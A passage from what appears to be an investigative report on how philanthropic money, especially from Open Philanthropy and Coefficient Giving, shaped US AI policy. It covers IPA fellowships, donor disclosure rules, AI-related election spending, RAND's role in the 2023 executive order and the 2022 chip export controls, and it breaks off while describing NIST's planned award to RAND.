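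Zwetsloot also rejected the idea that fellows from AI companies would serve their old employers. In his experience, some former employees are quite critical of the companies because of what they saw there.

### Ben Buchanan's move from CSET to the White House

An IPA assignment can differ from a sponsored fellowship, as Ben Buchanan's did. Matheny left CSET for the White House in 2021 and then brought in Buchanan, who was directing CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published details from government documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act.

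The documents show that Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits while he worked at the White House, and that the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month. If the reimbursements covered everything, as the documents indicate, neither Georgetown nor Open Philanthropy bore the cost of his work there. This seriously weakens any claim that a donor paid for a presidential adviser.

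Buchanan still had ties to CSET, which depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, and the official who recruited him had been CSET's director. Buchanan has described the move as a leave from his professorship, so he had a post at Georgetown to return to. These personal and institutional ties are reasons to ask how he was chosen and whether he stayed out of anything that affected Georgetown, but they were not payments for his government work.

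The Washington Examiner sees a possible conflict of interest between Buchanan's work on chip export controls and Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic. The conflict-of-interest law would have counted Georgetown's financial interests as Buchanan's own, but not an investment by a donor to a centre at Georgetown. Critics can reasonably argue that the law should cover more than the employer's interests, but that doesn't show that Buchanan broke it.

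Buchanan denied breaking any rules. He said Congress had passed the IPA to bring "technical academics into government to work on pressing issues", and that Biden and Trump had both used it to hire AI experts. Some agencies use the IPA routinely, although the Washington Examiner calls it a little-known law. The National Science Foundation alone asked for money to support 1,630 IPA positions in its 2025 budget.

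### Senator Cruz's letters to four agencies

On 1 July 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Transportation to ask who had done the work required by President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order had given federal agencies more than 100 tasks. The White House reported in April 2024 that they had completed the tasks due by then while hiring only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suspected that people on IPA assignments had done the work.

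In his letter to the Commerce Department, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, Cruz asked for:

- the name, title, office and duties of everyone working there under the IPA or a similar programme, with a copy of each written agreement;
- the number of people hired for AI work since October 2023, and their duties;
- the number of existing staff who had taken on AI work or moved to it full-time.

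He gave the agencies until 15 July to reply, after Commerce and the National Science Foundation did not answer his staff's earlier questions. He also complained in the letter that Commerce's budget request omitted the number of AI staff the department already had. These were reasonable requests from a committee that oversees the department, and the agreements would have shown who paid in each case.

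Cruz had a good point about record-keeping, since agencies do not have to report IPA assignments to the federal Office of Personnel Management. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the personnel office "does not know how often the program is being used", according to Axios. The auditors also saw advantages in the scheme, which gives agencies a quick way to fill skills gaps.

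Cruz's claims about money went further than his evidence. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, the press release that accompanied the letters, accuses large technology companies of funding officials. But the two funders he named, Moskovitz and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, were individuals. Cruz relied on a New York Post article for the claim that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council and the Defense and Commerce Departments.

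Buchanan's records show that IPA appointments sometimes cost agencies money, although Cruz also described the IPA as a way for agencies to get talent "at no cost". Cruz's own letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) shows this too, since he criticises the agency for asking Congress to help pay for its 1,630 IPA positions without saying which organisations the people came from.

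In the letters, Cruz also discussed officials who had worked for AI companies. He named Paul Christiano of the US AI Safety Institute, who had once led a team at OpenAI, and Tantum Collins of the National Security Council, who had spent five years at Google DeepMind. Cruz did not allege in the letters that either man was on outside pay, so these examples concern past jobs and not the IPA.

The letters do not appear to have led to any public findings. Axios predicted that they could begin a long investigation if Republicans won the Senate that November. Republicans did win, and Cruz became the committee's chairman. But when the Washington Examiner returned to the subject in April 2026, it quoted only his accusations from 2024, and his office did not answer its questions. The agencies may have replied privately. The letters are evidence of a senator's suspicion and of a gap in federal records,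 but without the replies they do not establish how many AI officials a donor was paying.

### Fellowships with other sponsors

Outside organisations were sponsoring government staff long before the AI safety movement began. The American Political Science Association (APSA) has run a congressional fellowship for decades, and its 2025–26 class included health professionals sponsored by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, according to APSA's *Fellowship FAQs*. The foundation works to change American health policy, so its relationship to a health fellow in Congress resembles Open Philanthropy's relationship to an AI fellow, and Stretton's rule would have to apply to both.

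Federal agencies have also sent their own employees to Congress through the same programme since the 1960s, and paid for them during the fellowship year, according to APSA's *Prospective Fellow Resources*. An agency has an interest in how Congress treats it, so it can have a conflict of interest even without a private donor. But an agency's money comes from the public and Congress can cut it off, whereas voters have no such control over a foundation.

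Schmidt is a closer parallel within AI. According to 2022 Politico reporting that Cruz cites, he used the IPA to help pay for his associates to work in the White House science office while it was developing AI policy. Schmidt made his fortune at Google and has no particular connection to effective altruism. His case supports the critics' concern that rich people can pay for staff in the offices that regulate their interests, but it shows that the concern is not limited to one movement.

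Horizon is unusual in having depended so heavily on one funder, in a field where Congress has very little expertise of its own. A health fellow joins an office that can consult many health specialists with different employers and views, whereas an AI fellow in 2023 may have been the only person in the office who understood the technology. Horizon also has a little influence beyond its own fellows. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists a grant from Horizon to the Federation of American Scientists, which also places experts in government.

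The alternative is for the government to pay. The US Digital Corps, a federal programme that brings early-career technologists into agencies, graduated its largest class so far in July 2026. Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief, told the graduates that "This government has starved for talent" (Robles, 2026, *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet*). Zwetsloot has likewise said of his own programme that fellowships are too small to meet the need and that the government should have permanent experts.

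Congress has been slower to hire its own AI staff. In October 2026 Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican active on AI safety, advertised for an AI fellow to join his personal staff in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, found no other House member who directly employed someone to work only on AI. Moran's recruit will have the same title as a Horizon fellow, but Moran will employ them directly.

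## How much of the funding is disclosed?

US law requires foundations and charities to name most of the organisations they fund, but it seldom requires charities to name their donors. Much of what outsiders know about AI safety funding therefore comes from voluntarily published grant databases and donor lists. Coefficient Giving and the think tanks it supports publish more than the law requires. Some groups that lobby for AI rules or spend money on elections publish much less.

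### What the law requires

Most American nonprofits file a yearly tax return that anyone can read, though its contents depend on the kind of organisation. Super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, report to the Federal Election Commission instead.

| Kind of body | Example | What the public can see | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
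| Private foundation | Good Ventures Foundation | Every grant, with recipient, purpose and amount; its own large contributors | Its reasons for choosing a grant |
| Public charity | RAND, CNAS | Grants over $5,000 to American organisations; pay of senior staff | Its donors' names |
| Host of donor-advised funds | National Philanthropic Trust | The same as other public charities | Which donor recommended which grant |
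| Social welfare organisation | Coefficient Giving Action Fund | Grants over $5,000; totals for political spending | Its donors' names |
| Super PAC | Leading the Future | Donors of more than $200; spending | Who funds a nonprofit or company that donates to it |
| Ordinary company | Coefficient Giving LLC | No public tax return | Nearly everything |

Public charities report their large donors to the tax authorities but remove the names from the public copy. Social welfare organisations, or 501(c)(4)s, have not had to give the authorities those names since 2020. CSET files no return of its own because it is part of Georgetown University.

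These rules make recommended grants hard to trace, especially when the recipient is abroad. An American public charity generally reports the region, purpose and amount of a foreign grant but not the recipient's name, so a grant to a British think tank may appear only as a payment to Europe. Private foundations must name their foreign recipients.

Donors have reasons besides privacy for using donor-advised funds. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains that grants from its donor-advised funds count as "public support" for the recipient, while grants from the Good Ventures Foundation or the Action Fund do not. An American charity usually needs about a third of its income to count as public support, or it may become a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. A group that depends heavily on Coefficient Giving is therefore less likely to become a private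 foundation if the money comes through a donor-advised fund, though this also keeps the funder's name out of the tax records.

The returns also appear late. They are due four and a half months after the end of an organisation's financial year, with an automatic six-month extension for those that ask. A charity that uses the calendar year could pay a grant in January 2025 and not report it until November 2026. Tax returns are useful for checking old claims about funding but of little help in assessing a current policy debate.

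### What the grants database contains

Coefficient Giving's database usually discloses grants much sooner than tax returns do, listing most within a few months. It also shows who selected a grant, which the payer's tax return may not. Open Philanthropy's entries generally gave a title, recipient, focus area, amount and date, but an entry for AI safety research at the University of Texas at Austin had no amount.

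The short descriptions in older entries often contained the most useful information. In one, Open Philanthropy described $1.87 million for the Center for AI Safety as an "exit grant" to cover about a year of operations. The amount alone would have suggested continued support. Another entry, for $264,666 to the University of Oxford, named Ciaran Martin as a leader of a project on protecting advanced AI from cyber theft. Martin was the first head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, a link nobody could have found from the database without his name.

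Coefficient Giving stopped writing these summaries in mid-2025, but the change seems to have been gradual. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a copy of a database entry dated September 2025, still describes the grant and names the staff member who recommended it. The entry records $10 million over three years for RAND's work on Canary. This is in addition to the eight grants made to RAND between 2023 and 2025 and brings the recorded total to $59.4 million. Coefficient Giving also still tells recipients that it will outline each grant's purpose and why it made the grant, which is more than its current policy commits it to.

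Some gaps result from how Coefficient Giving groups and edits its records. It combines some similar grants into one entry and says only that it "may" publish contracts, including those that resemble grants. Since 2023 it has left most individuals' names out of new entries, and it has removed some from old ones. This protects students and independent researchers but makes it harder to find out whether someone who now works in government once received a personal grant.

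Open Philanthropy never publishes some other grants. *Our process for publishing grant pages* lists three reasons: danger to the recipient, the recipient's wish for privacy, and harm to the work itself. The third covers contentious political work, where publication "could help their opponents prepare to counter them". That is a sensible reason for a campaigner to keep quiet, but it is also the exception most likely to hide the grants that a critic of AI policy funding would want to see. The current policy keeps a version of this exception.

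Outsiders cannot tell how much money these exceptions cover. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, counted 226 public AI safety grants from Coefficient Giving in 2025, worth about $400 million. Its author did not know the total for unpublished grants. Coefficient Giving's own figure for that year is lower, at $351 million, probably because it leaves out policy grants. The comparison shows that the database is fairly complete, but it does not show what is missing. Coefficient Giving could publish the number and total value of its unlisted grants each year without identifying anyone.

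### Conflicts of interest

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to keep a list of relationships and financial interests that could affect their judgement. The list covers relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and staff must update it at least once a year. The legal team may then recommend that the investigator tell the people approving the grant about a conflict, that an independent reviewer be brought in, or that someone else take over the investigation. The funder also discourages staff from joining the boards of groups it supports and bars them from trading in companies on a restricted list.

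These rules are serious, but they require only internal disclosure. Coefficient Giving does not promise to publish a conflict next to the grant it affects. In 2017, Open Philanthropy disclosed Holden Karnofsky's personal ties to OpenAI researchers on the grant page, but a reader of a recent entry cannot tell whether a similar relationship existed or whether anyone stepped aside because of it.

The policy applies to "all Coefficient Giving team members", and most of its detail concerns the staff who investigate grants. The published summary does not specify whether board members such as Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna count as team members, or how the company handles their connection to Anthropic, which is the largest potential conflict.

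### What the recipients publish

Epoch AI lists its donations with exact amounts, so a reader can calculate how much it depends on any one funder. CNAS and CSET group donors by ranges of amounts. RAND names donors who gave more than $100,000, without giving the amounts. No law requires these organisations to name their donors.

Funding bands are less precise than they look. CNAS can spread one donor's total over several lines. It lists the Japanese embassy twice, at $250,000–499,999 and at $10,000–24,999, and lists Amazon separately from its cloud subsidiary. CNAS's bands cover one year each, while CSET's seem to cover all giving since 2019, so a donor in CSET's top band may have stopped giving years ago.

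CSET lists "Anonymous" in two funding bands, with upper limits of $199,999 and $14,999. It does not say whether either entry covers more than one donor, but if each is a single donor, together they gave at most about 0.2% of what Open Philanthropy gave. That is too little to influence the whole centre, though it could pay for a study.

Some donor lists are honest but hard to interpret. RAND's list of donors who gave it unrestricted money in its 2025 financial year includes "National Philanthropic Trust (as recommended by Coefficient Giving)". A reader can infer that Coefficient Giving selected the gift, that the trust legally paid it and that it came to at least $100,000. The exact amount and the original donor are unknown. The money probably came from Good Ventures, but Coefficient Giving also advises other donors. Neither "Open Philanthropy" nor "Good Ventures" appears on the list.

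The trust appears again in the same list, among donors who gave for a particular purpose, but without a named recommender. The Canary gift was for a particular purpose and dates from about the end of RAND's financial year, so this entry could be its first payment, but it could equally be a gift from one of the trust's many other clients. RAND also lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, another host that Coefficient Giving uses, without a recommender. Coefficient Giving probably didn't recommend all of these gifts, but it may have recommended more than the labelled one.

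CNAS lists "DALHAP Investments Ltd. (via The RAND Corporation)" among its donors of $250,000–499,999. RAND lists DALHAP as a private-sector client, meaning that the company commissioned at least one project. Most likely, DALHAP paid RAND for a study and RAND hired CNAS to do part of it. RAND subtracts such subcontracts from the revenue it reports, so its accounts don't show how much money it passed on.

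Neither think tank discloses the subject of the work or DALHAP's owner. The company has also invested in Fairphone, a Dutch maker of repairable phones. Fairphone (2023) named it as an existing shareholder when announcing a €49 million investment, but did not name the people behind it. No public record connects DALHAP to Coefficient Giving, which funds both RAND and CNAS. A company register would be a better place to look for DALHAP's owner than another think tank's donor list.

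CNAS deserves some credit for this disclosure, because it could have listed RAND alone as the source. It also names the funders behind defence money that came through intermediaries, including a US European Command programme on Russia that paid through the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls and a nuclear weapons laboratory that paid through a consultancy. Anyone who looked only at the direct payers would miss some of CNAS's military and private funding.

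### Disclosure in testimony and reports

Few officials check a think tank's website before reading its report or hearing its expert. The House of Representatives requires non-government witnesses to disclose any federal grants, federal contracts or foreign government money related to the subject of the hearing. The rule does not cover private gifts, and the Senate has no equivalent rule that applies to all its committees. A RAND researcher testifying to the House about military AI would have to report relevant Pentagon contracts but could leave out money from Coefficient Giving.

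Coefficient Giving lets recipients decide whether to disclose its funding in published research. Researchers may name it if their field's rules or their own idea of honesty suggest they should, but "if you would rather leave it out, that's fine too." This looks more like modesty than concealment, since the funder also tells recipients that it wants no special recognition. Still, a paper can omit its main funder without breaking any condition of the grant. CSET has rules on disclosing its employees' conflicts of interest but has not committed to naming its main donor in each report.

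Independent ratings mostly measure what think tanks put on their websites. Transparify, a project that scored think tanks in the 2010s, gave four stars out of five to those that listed donors in at least four narrow funding bands and had little anonymous money. It gave two to those that named donors but published hardly any financial detail. By that standard, the current donor lists of CNAS and CSET would probably earn about four stars and RAND's about two. The Quincy Institute, a foreign policy think tank that favours military restraint, has run a funding tracker since 2025. The tracker focuses on money from governments and defence contractors, so it is a better guide to CNAS's arms-industry donors than to its philanthropic ones. Neither project identifies who paid for a particular report.

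### Advocacy groups that name no donors

The Secure AI Project promotes state laws that would make AI companies publish safety plans. It does not disclose its donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). Its leader, Nick Beckstead, worked at Open Philanthropy for seven years, and its policy director also worked there. These careers are a good reason to ask whether Coefficient Giving funds the project, but they are not evidence that it does.

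State lobbying records show more about how the Secure AI Project spends its money than about where the money comes from. The Secure AI Project and another advocacy group, Encode AI, together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska from January to mid-March 2026. They hired the same law firm within days of each other. The Washington Examiner found similar efforts in Utah and Tennessee. It also found that Encode AI had donated $10,000 to the campaign of a Utah legislator who then introduced a bill Encode AI supported.

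Encode AI's donors are easier to find. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and recent tax filings show further grants from organisations linked to him. When a group doesn't disclose its donors, reporters can often find them by searching the funders' tax returns. This fails if the money came from an individual or a donor-advised fund. The returns also appear late, so a group can lobby for a whole legislative session before they are available.

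### Who pays for the election spending?

A super PAC has to name its donors, but if one of them is a social welfare organisation, the public record shows that organisation's name but not its own donors. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) uses the common term "dark money" for election spending whose sources are hidden this way. This is legal, and both sides of the argument over AI regulation have set up organisations that can do it.

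Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that supports AI safety rules, passed at least $5.5 million to three super PACs, one nonpartisan, one Democratic and one Republican, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. At the time, its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections. If the group kept to that condition, the $5.5 million came from donors it has not named. It told Transformer that it does not comment on donors.

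Even with Anthropic's condition, its $20 million may have indirectly increased the group's election spending. The money can pay for staff, polling and issue advertisements, so the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

Some donors gave directly to the super PACs, so their names are public. They include Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. Cohen told Transformer that using a nonprofit to shield other donors "seems pretty standard". Based on federal records, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million.

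Leading the Future, the main group on the other side, is more open about its election funding. It raises its election money directly as a super PAC and names all its donors, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It also funds Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that doesn't disclose its donors and campaigns for rules the industry prefers. Transformer considers that a smaller problem, because Build American AI is not the group's main way of influencing elections.

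Leading the Future is less open about whom it pays. It has sent more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, where company owners can stay anonymous, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules by hiding who ultimately received the money. It does not allege that any donor is hidden. Public First Action discloses less than Leading the Future about its donors but more about its spending.

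Election reports appear much sooner than tax returns, but voters may still not see donations from the last few weeks of a campaign. Building the Future, a super PAC set up by Leading the Future to support data centres, reported no donations up to 30 September 2026. It then spent $400,000 on a race in South Carolina. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) concludes that it must have raised money after the cut-off. Super PACs report donations received after mid-October only once the election is over.

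Published totals for the two sides are hard to compare. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million given by AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic's gifts even though they support the opposite side from Brockman's. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports $48 million spent by AI safety groups and individual donors, but does not name the organisation that produced the figure. The first total covers money given and the second covers money spent, and some of the same money may be in both.

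Some donors behind the $48 million have ties to effective altruism. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, is active in the movement's New York community and has given to candidates in both parties. Another contributor, the Guardrails Alliance, combines a super PAC with a 501(c)(4), so part of the $11.7 million it has raised may have come from unnamed donors. Curi reports no donation by Coefficient Giving to any of the election groups. If the Coefficient Giving Action Fund supported one in 2026, the grant might not appear on its tax return until late 2027, a year after the vote.

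### The foreign agents complaint

On 21 November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank that had received Open Philanthropy funding, should have registered under a stricter disclosure law, the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal, such as a government or a private organisation based abroad, to register with the Justice Department and report their activities and income.

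The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* reproduces part of the letter, in which Cruz called the think tank's American branch a "shell subsidiary" with a virtual office. He wrote that its leaders and most of its directors were based abroad or were foreign citizens. He listed its political activities as sending comments to federal agencies, speaking at a Senate forum on AI, lobbying officials and hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. Wiley Rein's *Senator Urges DOJ To Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024) adds that he wanted the department's records on the matter by 12 December.

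Cruz had an arguable legal case. The act's definition of political activity includes trying to change an agency's policy, and its exemption for scholarly work does not cover people who also engage in political activity. The act could therefore apply to an American branch that takes orders from a British parent. But most of what Cruz described is ordinary think tank work. If that work required registration, many foreign universities and research institutes that respond to American consultations would have to register too.

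His broader claim, that European governments were shaping American policy through the Centre, had less support. The letter's evidence for it was mainly the joint conference and some research the Centre had done with the British institute. Much of the Centre's money was American. Open Philanthropy lists four grants to it from November 2024 and February 2025, totalling $4.4 million. This makes the Centre an odd example of foreign governments buying influence, though it would not settle the legal question, since the act also covers foreign direction and control.

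The Justice Department did not have to act on the senator's letter, and Garland left office two months later. In February 2025 the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage. That made a prosecution over public comments and a conference very unlikely, although the department could still sue to require registration.

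## What part did funded groups play in particular government decisions?

RAND staff helped draft part of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and former CSET researchers planned much of the US ban on selling advanced chips to China. Funded groups also advised the British government in 2023, though mostly after the prime minister had decided to act. In a fourth case, the US standards agency NIST planned to pay RAND for AI safety research, and members of Congress from both parties objected to how NIST was choosing recipients. There is no record of a donor asking for any of these decisions. In the first three cases, powerful people without such funding wanted much the same thing.

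### RAND and the executive order of October 2023

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. The dispute over RAND mostly concerns section 4, and especially its reporting requirements. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence.

The text in the Federal Register (2023) required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected their models from theft. They also had to share safety test results, including whether a model could help someone make biological weapons or could copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and power. The Commerce Department would set the permanent limits after consulting the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence, among others.

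Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, had put similar ideas to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier. *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) made six proposals, the last two about gene synthesis. Before joining RAND, Alstott had managed programmes at IARPA and worked on technology and security in the White House.

| Alstott's proposals | The order |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips report them, secure them and check who uses them | Owners report clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second; officials propose rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models |
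| Developers protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers report how they protect models above the same limit |
| Independent experts assess these models and can delay unsafe ones | Developers report the results of their own tests |
| Companies and government share safety problems in a legal "safe harbor" | Nothing similar in the reporting section |
| Sellers of synthetic genes check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences | Officials write a screening framework for the industry |

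The order did not fully match the six proposals, although Senator Ted Cruz later wrote that it captured all of them. Alstott wanted outside assessments like the aviation regulator's reviews of rocket launches, while the order mostly called for information. The order's limit for computing clusters, 10²⁰ operations a second, was also much higher than his. A cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of the time, would fall well short of it.

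The closest match between Alstott's testimony and the order is the limit of 10²⁶ total calculations used to train a model. The identical number suggests a common source, but the White House could have taken it from his public testimony, or he could have learned from former colleagues what officials were considering. It was also a convenient round number for anyone who wanted a limit just above what existing models had used. The order set a second limit of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data, a figure that doesn't appear in Alstott's testimony.

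Better evidence comes from RAND itself. The Washington Examiner reported that RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told staff at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an important White House action due the following week. That December, Politico reported that a senior information scientist at RAND, very probably Alstott, and some colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4.

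Cruz summarised Politico's report in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. The letter is hostile and contains mistakes. Cruz described Matheny as a current trustee of Anthropic, a post Matheny had left nine months earlier, and called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies. He also wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted" that RAND helped to draft the order. Matheny reportedly made the weaker claim that RAND's analysis informed the order, which it could have done without supplying any of the text.

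RAND's spokesperson said it made initial recommendations for some provisions. This fits most of what Politico reported, because a recommended provision may well be written as a draft. RAND also told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. That may be true of the drafting, but Alstott noted that his own testimony built on evidence Matheny had already given to Congress. Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail, and a full answer would settle more than either side's public statements have.

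The link to Open Philanthropy's money is weaker. The funder made the larger of its two 2023 gifts to RAND in the month Biden signed the order, when the drafting must have been nearly finished. It later supported RAND's technology and security policy centre, which Alstott directed, but there is no record of the funder asking RAND to work on the order or seeing a draft. Alstott had worked in the same White House offices, so officials could easily have turned to him without a donor's involvement.

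Many other people shaped the order. Bos reports in *Obama Quietly Advised White House On Artificial Intelligence, Aides Say* that Obama spent about five months advising on AI policy, approaching technology companies and joining video calls with senior officials. Ben Buchanan, who had come from CSET, was also advising the White House on AI. RAND very probably affected the reporting requirements, but the order covered so many other subjects that RAND could not have written most of it.

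Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but a 2026 order gives agencies some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Former CSET staff and the chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Companies could apply for licences, but officials would normally refuse. Under the foreign direct product rule, the controls also covered many goods made abroad with American technology. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) reported that American citizens working in China now needed a licence to support advanced chip development there.

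The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reconstructs the decision from interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymous. At CSET, Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan had co-written reports urging America and its allies to tighten control over chips and chipmaking equipment. Matheny sat on the National Security Commission on AI, and Chris McGuire led research there. The commission recommended export controls in 2021. By the end of that year all five men were working in the Biden administration.

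They had instructions to start on the equipment controls before Biden took office, and they later extended the plan to AI chips. Several former officials called Chhabra a key architect because he secured the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments. Biden approved the controls by early 2022, while Matheny was still at the White House. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential bodies outside government on the subject.

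Buchanan gives a similar account in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. In 2020 he argued in the magazine Foreign Affairs that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. He was persuaded by research on "scaling laws" by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic. It showed that AI models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. Buchanan and a few colleagues spent 2021 and 2022 arguing inside the White House for controls. He has an obvious reason to stress his own group's importance, but the officials who spoke to The Wire China support him on the main points.

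Buchanan favoured the most aggressive controls possible, but he did not get everything he wanted. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had to weigh other interests. In one meeting, someone told Buchanan that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory but the government was dealing with practice. He accepts that a decision to cut China off from such important technology should have to survive objections from other departments.

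### Who else wanted the chip controls?

The first Trump administration had already imposed extensive restrictions of a similar kind. In 2019 it barred companies from supplying American technology to the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei without a licence. Suppliers got round this by shipping from other countries, so in 2020 officials used the foreign direct product rule to stop Taiwan's TSMC making chips for Huawei. They also restricted China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, and pressed the Netherlands to limit sales of advanced chipmaking machines. CSET opened only in 2019, so it is unlikely to have been responsible for much of this.

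Sullivan wanted America to keep "as large of a lead as possible" because he saw military and intelligence advantages at stake. Biden asked for narrow chip controls but told his team to "go for the jugular" in the wider technological contest with China. Nvidia was about to begin full production of its H100, which added to the pressure. So did the large military exercises China held around Taiwan in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House, visited the island. One former official said the exercises made the controls more urgent but did not cause them.

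The Defense Department and the other agencies had their own reasons to support the policy. Buchanan recalls that the official justification concerned uses of the chips such as nuclear weapons work and code-breaking, and that it would hold even if AI never became very powerful. The Pentagon also seems to have favoured tough limits. One person told The Wire China that in 2023 Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to one about to be banned, and that the White House and the other three departments refused.

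Republicans in Congress wanted the administration to go further. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review criticising Commerce for favouring companies over national security. Liza Tobin, a China specialist who served on the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden, later criticised Trump for loosening the limits on chip sales. These critics' distrust of China's military did not depend on philanthropic grants.

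The former CSET researchers probably made the most difference to the scope of the controls. Trump's officials had mainly targeted particular companies, whereas the 2022 rule covered all of China and set limits based on computing performance. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis told The Wire China that the complete loss of AI chip sales was one of the biggest surprises. The timing also suggests their influence, because the rule came out the month before ChatGPT brought AI to general attention. Without Buchanan's group, the United States would probably still have tightened controls on Chinese chipmaking, but it might have left AI chips until later.

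Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) argues that the controls gave "every indication" of being carefully directed by CSET. Its evidence is that senior officials had called for such controls while they worked at CSET. This shows that the officials brought their ideas into government, as they freely admit, but not that CSET directed them once they were there. They also still had to persuade Sullivan, Biden and four departments.

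A worry about technological superiority had led Open Philanthropy to found CSET, but within four years people from the think tank had helped to produce a policy meant to secure the largest possible lead. This also makes it hard to argue that the donors dictated the controls. But their money may still have had a large, unplanned effect by paying for research and bringing together the people who later designed the controls.

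Open Philanthropy's own view may have changed. By May 2025 it was funding work by IST, a security think tank, on enforcing chip controls and closing loopholes (IST 2025). Chhabra has since become head of national security policy at Anthropic, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. This later job is poor evidence of his motives in 2022, but it gives Anthropic an experienced advocate for the chip controls the company supports.

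Other funded groups became involved too late to affect the original decision. Three weeks after the controls came out, CNAS held an event with the official in charge of them, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). The Horizon Fellowship was only starting its first class in 2022. One of its fellows later worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Commerce bureau that enforces them, according to profiles that the Washington Examiner found.

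Senator Jim Banks also had a Horizon fellow in his office before he introduced a bill in August 2025 that would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Funded people worked on the subject in these placements, but nobody has shown that a bill or rule would have been different without them.

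### The January 2025 rule and later changes

The "AI diffusion" rule, which the Biden administration issued on 13 January 2025, was separate from the 2022 controls. It covered sales of AI chips around the world, partly because officials feared that China was buying them through countries such as the United Arab Emirates. In CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework*, Allen described the rule as an emergency measure from officials who thought it mattered a great deal that America reach very powerful AI before China.

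The Trump administration rescinded the diffusion rule in May 2025 but kept the basic controls on China. The Washington Examiner blurs the two by describing Buchanan's work on chip exports and then reporting that Trump rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports". Readers could wrongly conclude that the policy Buchanan helped to design had ended. Trump did relax the controls in August 2025, when he reversed his own ban on selling China two less powerful chips in return for 15% of the revenue.

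His administration has since tightened the rules again. From 19 November 2026, companies need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to an explanation the law firm Morrison Foerster gave that month. The rule addresses a gap in the earlier controls, which let Chinese laboratories use chips abroad that they could not import. Open Philanthropy had funded work on such gaps, but there is no record connecting that work to this rule.

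### NIST's planned award to RAND

Biden's order required NIST to write guidelines for testing advanced AI, and NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute to do this. By late 2023, NIST was planning to fund research by outside groups, and press reports named RAND as an intended recipient. The plan looked bad because RAND had just helped draft the order that created the work.

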